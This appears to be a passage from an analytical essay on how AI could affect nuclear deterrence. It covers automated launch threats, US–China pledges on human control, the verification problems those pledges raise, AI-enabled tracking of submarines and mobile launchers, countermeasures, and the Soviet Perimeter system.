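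This is a good answer to the claim that AI will transform deterrence, but only a partial answer to the worry about misperception. Lonergan gives a further reason for that worry. Deterrence needs reassurance as well as threats, because opponents must believe they will escape punishment if they comply. If they think software might strike anyway, or that nobody could stop it in time, they have less reason to hold back.

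Schwartz and Horowitz instead ask whether automation helps a state that makes nuclear threats on purpose. They surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about a fictional crisis in 2030, in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that humans controlled the launch, and others read that a computer would launch automatically if it detected an intervention.

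Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. Members of parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down, but if about half of them read each version, that is a difference of about five people, which chance could easily produce.

Respondents were told that the automated system existed, so the survey could not test whether they would misjudge a real one. A government would have to work out whether Russia was bluffing, which Schwartz and Horowitz accept would be very hard. The politicians were more willing to give way to the automated threat, even though they did not, on average, find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that greater uncertainty may explain this. If so, a state that wanted to frighten its rivals would have a reason to keep them uncertain about its AI.

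### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States that year in a paper on responsible practices. US officials then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

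Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he would not call this an agreement. The two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. That sentence is narrower than the American pledge, covering the decision but not the information used to make it. Chris McGuire, another former official, said in the same conversation that reading the commitment as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command was "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to greatly benefit early warning.

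Russia has made no comparable joint statement, although a US official urged both Moscow and Beijing in May 2024 to commit to human control. Jensen and colleagues count Russia among the states that have endorsed human control in some form, but Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that Russia had not yet taken a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, ruled out replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons only for now, saying in December 2024 that it was "currently impractical" because his forces had not fully studied the technology.

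The United States and China went further in September 2026, agreeing after a summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The sentences announcing the channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not define an incident. The American version refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, while the Chinese version refers to AI.

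Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons, so it could apply to drones and targeting systems whose actions a rival might misread. But Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Trump also opposed global AI rules at the summit (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

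### Checking a promise of human control

An inspector would first need to know what the promise meant. A system with a human "in the loop" waits for someone to approve its action, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless someone stops it. Su and colleagues found that states had not agreed on such terms, or on which steps before a launch humans must control.

A clear definition would not solve the problem, because the only difference between the two arrangements could be a software setting that the operator could change after the inspector left. Schwartz and Horowitz add that states are very unlikely to share the source code, for fear that an enemy would find a weakness in it. Even an inspector who confirmed that an officer approved every launch order could not tell whether the officer had used independent judgement or given in to automation bias.

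IST drew three findings from its April 2025 workshop on AI and nuclear command, which it set out in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025):

- Strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions, and their absence raises the risk of miscalculation.
- Policy, military and technical specialists urgently need war games designed to test decision-support tools under pressure.
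- No existing framework can credibly certify and verify AI in military systems, let alone in nuclear command.

These conclusions come from expert discussion rather than experiments. In December 2025, IST announced a second phase of the project, funded by Longview Philanthropy. It includes an executive committee and four working groups. The groups will study competition over AI, views from different countries, technical development, and norms and governance.

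Some of Su and colleagues' proposals would reduce misjudgement without requiring access to anyone's code. They suggest rules for military behaviour, modelled on the US-Soviet agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). For example, if autonomous vessels had to keep a set distance from foreign warships, each side could check compliance with its own sensors. Su and colleagues also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which might have to cover aircraft and other platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. They believe no such autonomous system is in operation yet, so states would have less to give up now than later. But a ban would face the same problem of hidden software.

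They also recommend that nuclear-armed states publish their plans for AI and set up hotlines for incidents. Published plans could make states less likely to overrate or underrate each other, but only if rivals believed them. A hotline is better suited to a machine's unintended act, because the state that owned the machine could explain within minutes that no commander had ordered it. But a state that had planned the attack could say the same. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, argue for regular contact before a crisis, which would give each side a record by which to judge the other's honesty.

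## Whether AI-enabled sensing threatens second-strike forces

Submarines and mobile missile launchers can survive a first strike because the attacker does not know where they are, whereas fixed silos can be targeted years in advance. AI-enabled sensing, the use of AI to find and track forces in sensor data, could remove that protection. If it did, or if leaders believed it had, a nuclear-armed state could no longer be sure it could retaliate.

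### How forces hide and how AI searches for them

A ballistic-missile submarine stays submerged for weeks, moving slowly and making little noise. Searchers mostly have to listen for it, because seawater blocks light and most radio waves. Sound bends as it passes through layers of warmer and colder water, so even a nearby submarine can be inaudible. Ships, waves and animals also add background noise.

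A mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle that carries a missile. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) describe launchers moving between hiding places such as tunnels, bridges and camouflage nets. They say the launchers are arguably the hardest part of the Russian and Chinese nuclear forces to destroy.

Optical satellites cannot see through cloud. Radar satellites can, but their images are harder to interpret, and radio receivers detect a launcher only when its crew transmits. AI can combine data from these sources much faster than human analysts can. Suppose a radar image shows a truck-sized object in a forest, a receiver picked up a short transmission nearby an hour earlier, and last week's photographs show fresh tracks. A drone operator could use these clues together to decide where to look, even though none of them identifies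 a launcher on its own. A model trained on years of images could also learn which support vehicles tend to leave a base before the launchers do.

At sea, AI can search long recordings for faint patterns and estimate where a submarine could have gone since the last contact. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives the example of Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that sought to build ocean datasets and train software to outperform people at tracking. He adds that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect submarines passing through.

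False contacts are a serious problem because submarines are rare. If sensors pick up 10,000 other sounds for every submarine and software wrongly flags 1 percent of them, searchers have 100 false contacts to check for each real one.

### From detection to a strike that arrives in time

After finding a launcher, an attacker must identify it, track it, send its position to a weapon, and hit it before it moves away. AI can speed up the analysis, but it does not make existing missiles fly faster.

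Suppose that analysis takes ten minutes, the attacking missile flies for 30 minutes, and the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour. By the time the missile arrives, the launcher could be almost 27 kilometres away, anywhere in an area of about 2,200 square kilometres. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the area shrinks by 40 percent, to about 1,300 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within three kilometres, covering that area would still take at least 47 warheads. Roads and terrain would narrow the search. To do much better, the attacker would have to update the missile's target in flight or keep weapons close to the launcher.

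The attacker would also have to do this to every launcher at nearly the same moment, because the first explosions would warn the rest. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate, particularly in a crisis, when the other side would be hiding its forces. He makes an exception for a surprise attack in peacetime. He is also doubtful about underwater drones, which have little room for batteries and cannot easily communicate through water. Watching even the few passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take a great many sensors.

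These obstacles may not be permanent. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large lead in AI could threaten its rivals' ability to retaliate. In a related post, Pimpale suggests that AI-assisted research could make it practical to design and build the missing equipment at scale, including sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers. AI might help engineers develop better batteries and cheaper sensors.

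Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that automated AI research could bring a sudden jump in capability, and they want governments to watch for it. But they point out that a state would still have to integrate the new systems into a large military bureaucracy and rehearse thousands of steps without alerting its target. AI could speed up the research much more easily than it could speed up this rehearsal.

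### The odds of finding everything

A disarming strike has to find nearly all of an opponent's forces, which is much harder than finding most of them. If an attacker finds each of *n* targets with probability *p*, and finding one has no bearing on finding another, the chance of finding them all is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(all found) = *p*ⁿ

If an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, it will find all ten only about 35 percent of the time. If the chance for each is 50 percent, it will find all ten about 0.1 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of finding all ten, it would need about a 99 percent chance of finding each one.

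If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each of 100 mobile launchers, about ten survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 1 in 38,000. Even these figures overstate the attacker's chances, because they assume that every target found is destroyed. If tracking and destruction also succeed 90 percent of the time each, the chance of eliminating all ten submarines falls to about 4 percent.

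The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all ten submarines share a design flaw that the attacker has a 90 percent chance of learning to hear, the attacker finds either all ten or none, so the chance of finding them all rises from 35 to 90 percent. If instead the attacker has enough ships to follow only nine submarines, each submarine still faces a 90 percent risk, but the chance of finding them all is zero.

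In practice, both kinds of link are likely. Submarines in port and launchers in their garages are easy to find together, so the calculation that assumes independence understates the danger of a surprise attack. A crisis has the opposite effect, because the forces disperse and the searchers have to divide their attention. Using one AI model to interpret every sensor would also link the attacker's errors, as it would in early warning.

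A few surviving weapons may be enough to deter an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* counts 192 missiles on 12 Russian submarines, or 16 on each, and each missile can carry several warheads. One surviving submarine could therefore destroy at least 16 cities if it received a launch order and its missiles reached their targets.

AI-enabled sensing and missile defence are more threatening to second-strike forces together than either would be alone. American defences cannot stop a full attack by a major nuclear power, but a few surviving missiles would be easier to intercept than hundreds. Pimpale notes that better defences would let an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike.

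### American, Russian and Chinese forces

In February 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Averting AI Armageddon*, a comparison of the three countries. The report argues that China's build-up has turned a nuclear order led by two powers into a more volatile one with three. According to the report, the risk from a given use of AI depends on the role of humans, how far the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. For hidden forces, the last factor depends on whether AI helps the searcher more than the hider.

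The United States has around 1,770 deployed warheads, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that about 100 tactical bombs are at European bases. Its intercontinental missiles are all in silos, so it relies on submarines to hide its weapons, and it keeps a much larger share of its warheads on them than Russia or China does. It would therefore be hurt most if submarines became easy to track. But neither rival has publicly shown that it can follow American submarines across an ocean, and American sensing is a large part of what Russia and China fear.

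Russia spreads its strategic warheads more widely, across about 330 intercontinental missiles, which carry most of them, as well as submarines and 58 bombers. In January 2026, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), a website that tracks the arsenal, listed 198 mobile missiles. If all of them had dispersed and an attacker had an independent 0.9 probability of destroying each one, about 20 would survive, not counting submarines.

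Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 warheads. It probably stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers. Kristensen and colleagues think about 34 may have been on missiles in January 2026, but stress that this is very uncertain. An opponent launching a surprise attack could therefore target storage sites and bases, which do not move. Hiding would protect most of the force only after crews had fitted the warheads and dispersed, and AI that detected these preparations could give an opponent a reason to attack sooner.

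China is making its nuclear forces harder to eliminate. Its older submarine missile, the JL-2, cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China, and the Pentagon believes the longer-range JL-3 has replaced it on every submarine. The longer range lets submarines threaten more of the United States without passing through narrow straits that might contain sensors. China is also building more submarines and developing three new fields of missile silos.

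Some evidence suggests that these efforts have reassured Moscow and Beijing. Participants at a workshop run by the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory judged that leaders in both capitals generally believe the balance is shifting in their favour. CGSR (2026) attributes this belief to their progress in assuring retaliation despite improving American precision weapons and missile defences. This is an American reading of the leaders' views rather than their own testimony. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes all three countries as still trying to fill perceived gaps in their deterrents.

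### Countermeasures and their costs

States that fear AI-enabled sensing can use the measures below to defeat it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest most of them. The listed drawbacks combine their warnings with inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | Effect on the search | Cost to stability |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | The attacker has more objects to check and hit | Inspectors find it harder to count real launchers |
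| Faster or more frequent movement | The attacker has a larger area to cover | Dispersal in a crisis can look like preparation for a strike |
| Radio silence | Launchers give away fewer signals | Crews may need authority to fire without a new order |
| False data fed to sensors | The attacker's software draws the wrong picture | The software may report launch preparations that are not happening |
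| Jamming or destroying satellites | The attacker loses track of launchers | The target may think a nuclear attack is about to begin |
| Submarines kept in defended waters near home | Hostile ships and drones cannot get close | Conventional fighting nearby can endanger nuclear forces |
| More warheads and launchers | More weapons survive | Rivals may build more in response |

Some of these measures take little effort compared with the search they defeat. In the earlier illustration, a launcher that drove twice as fast would force the attacker to cover four times the area. The researcher Edward Geist, whose argument Lonergan summarises, expects AI to act as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective and helps nuclear deterrence hold. His argument is plausible because a searcher has to be right about almost every target, so a hider needs to keep only a few of them secret.

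The most dangerous measures in the table are those that loosen control over weapons or blind an opponent. Giving launcher crews authority to fire makes it harder for an attacker to cut them off from their leaders, but it also makes an unauthorised or accidental launch more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani see a particular danger in countries such as India and Pakistan, which have less experience running a nuclear arsenal and less money to spend on it. Decoys and extra communication links are safer because they help a state retaliate without helping it strike first.

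China's silos show how a defensive measure can alarm a rival. An attacker that could not tell loaded silos from empty ones would have to hit them all, but outsiders trying to count China's warheads cannot easily tell them apart either. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's estimate of China's arsenal only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and US officials have repeatedly said that China will become a nuclear "peer" or "near peer". Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China will match the American arsenal.

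### Confidence and risky automation

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways. Automation can add speed and endurance but reduce reliability. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from the extra speed, while one that expects to lose its leaders or weapons in the first hour may accept the lower reliability. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could find automation relatively more tempting.

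Horowitz thinks confidence may be one reason senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions. Strategic Command's plan to speed up decisions with AI fits this explanation less well, although it keeps humans in authority. Horowitz calls the relationship an empirical question, and outsiders have little data to answer it. SIPRI describes how far states are putting AI into their nuclear command systems as an area of "growing uncertainty".

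The Soviet Perimeter system is a historical test, although it used no machine learning. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the Soviet Union built it out of fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order.

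Specialists disagree about how much Perimeter could do without people. Some say seismic, radiation and atmospheric sensors allowed it to work by itself. Others, according to the blog Russian Defense Policy, say its designers considered these sensors but never included them.

Perimeter supports Horowitz's argument, since the Soviet Union automated out of fear for its second strike. But it had thousands of warheads, and feared that nobody would be left to order their use. Confidence in a second strike therefore requires confidence in the command system as well as the weapons.

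The Perimeter case also complicates the idea that insecurity leads to dangerous automation. A leader who trusted the system had less reason to launch on warning, because he could expect retaliation even if he waited and an attack killed him. The system may have reduced the risk of a hasty launch while adding the risk of a malfunction.

Russia has not given up Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, even if Moscow now feels more secure, as the Livermore workshop concluded. Podvig, who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, titled a 2026 post "Is the Dead Hand back? Well, it never went away". Fear may explain why a state builds such a system, but having the system then helps the state feel safe.

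Horowitz also suggests that autocrats may adopt risky automation because they trust machines more than their own soldiers. The Soviet Union was both autocratic and afraid of decapitation, so this one case cannot fully separate the two causes. Fear of decapitation explains Perimeter better, because the system passed authority down to officers whom a suspicious ruler would have wanted to bypass.

Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, first known as Status-6, is a more recent example. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) describes a weapon that would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, avoid antisubmarine defences by itself and strike the American coast, presumably after an American first strike. Poseidon fits Horowitz's argument, although Russia could also want such a weapon for prestige or to make threats.

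### Fear of a capability that does not exist

A state has no reliable way to confirm that its submarines are still hidden. A rival that had learned to track them would keep this secret, because disclosure would prompt the owner to change its routes or equipment. The owner would therefore notice nothing unusual either way. If its leaders put the chance that a rival can track its submarines at 5 percent, a quiet year would give them no reason to lower that figure. Submarines also serve for decades, so a navy has to consider how sensors might improve over that time.

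Estimates of rivals' forces have been badly wrong before. Kristensen and colleagues recall that in 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 nuclear warheads by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for that year was in the low 200s. Estimates of a rival's tracking software could be further off, because it leaves less physical evidence than warheads do.

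A state that fears for its deterrent might build more warheads, disperse its launchers or give crews authority to fire. These steps carry the same risks whether or not the feared capability exists. Goldstein and Salib, in a 2025 commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, argue that if advanced AI did challenge nuclear deterrence, countries would adopt high-risk strategies to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. A country that mistakenly believed its deterrent was failing would have the same motive.

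The searching state can also overestimate its own ability to find a rival's forces. Horowitz expects users to trust a new military technology too much at first, then too little, until experience brings their trust into line with its performance. In the early period, leaders who overrated their surveillance might take greater risks in a crisis. They could test the software against their own submarines in exercises, but they could not fully test it against a rival's without attacking.
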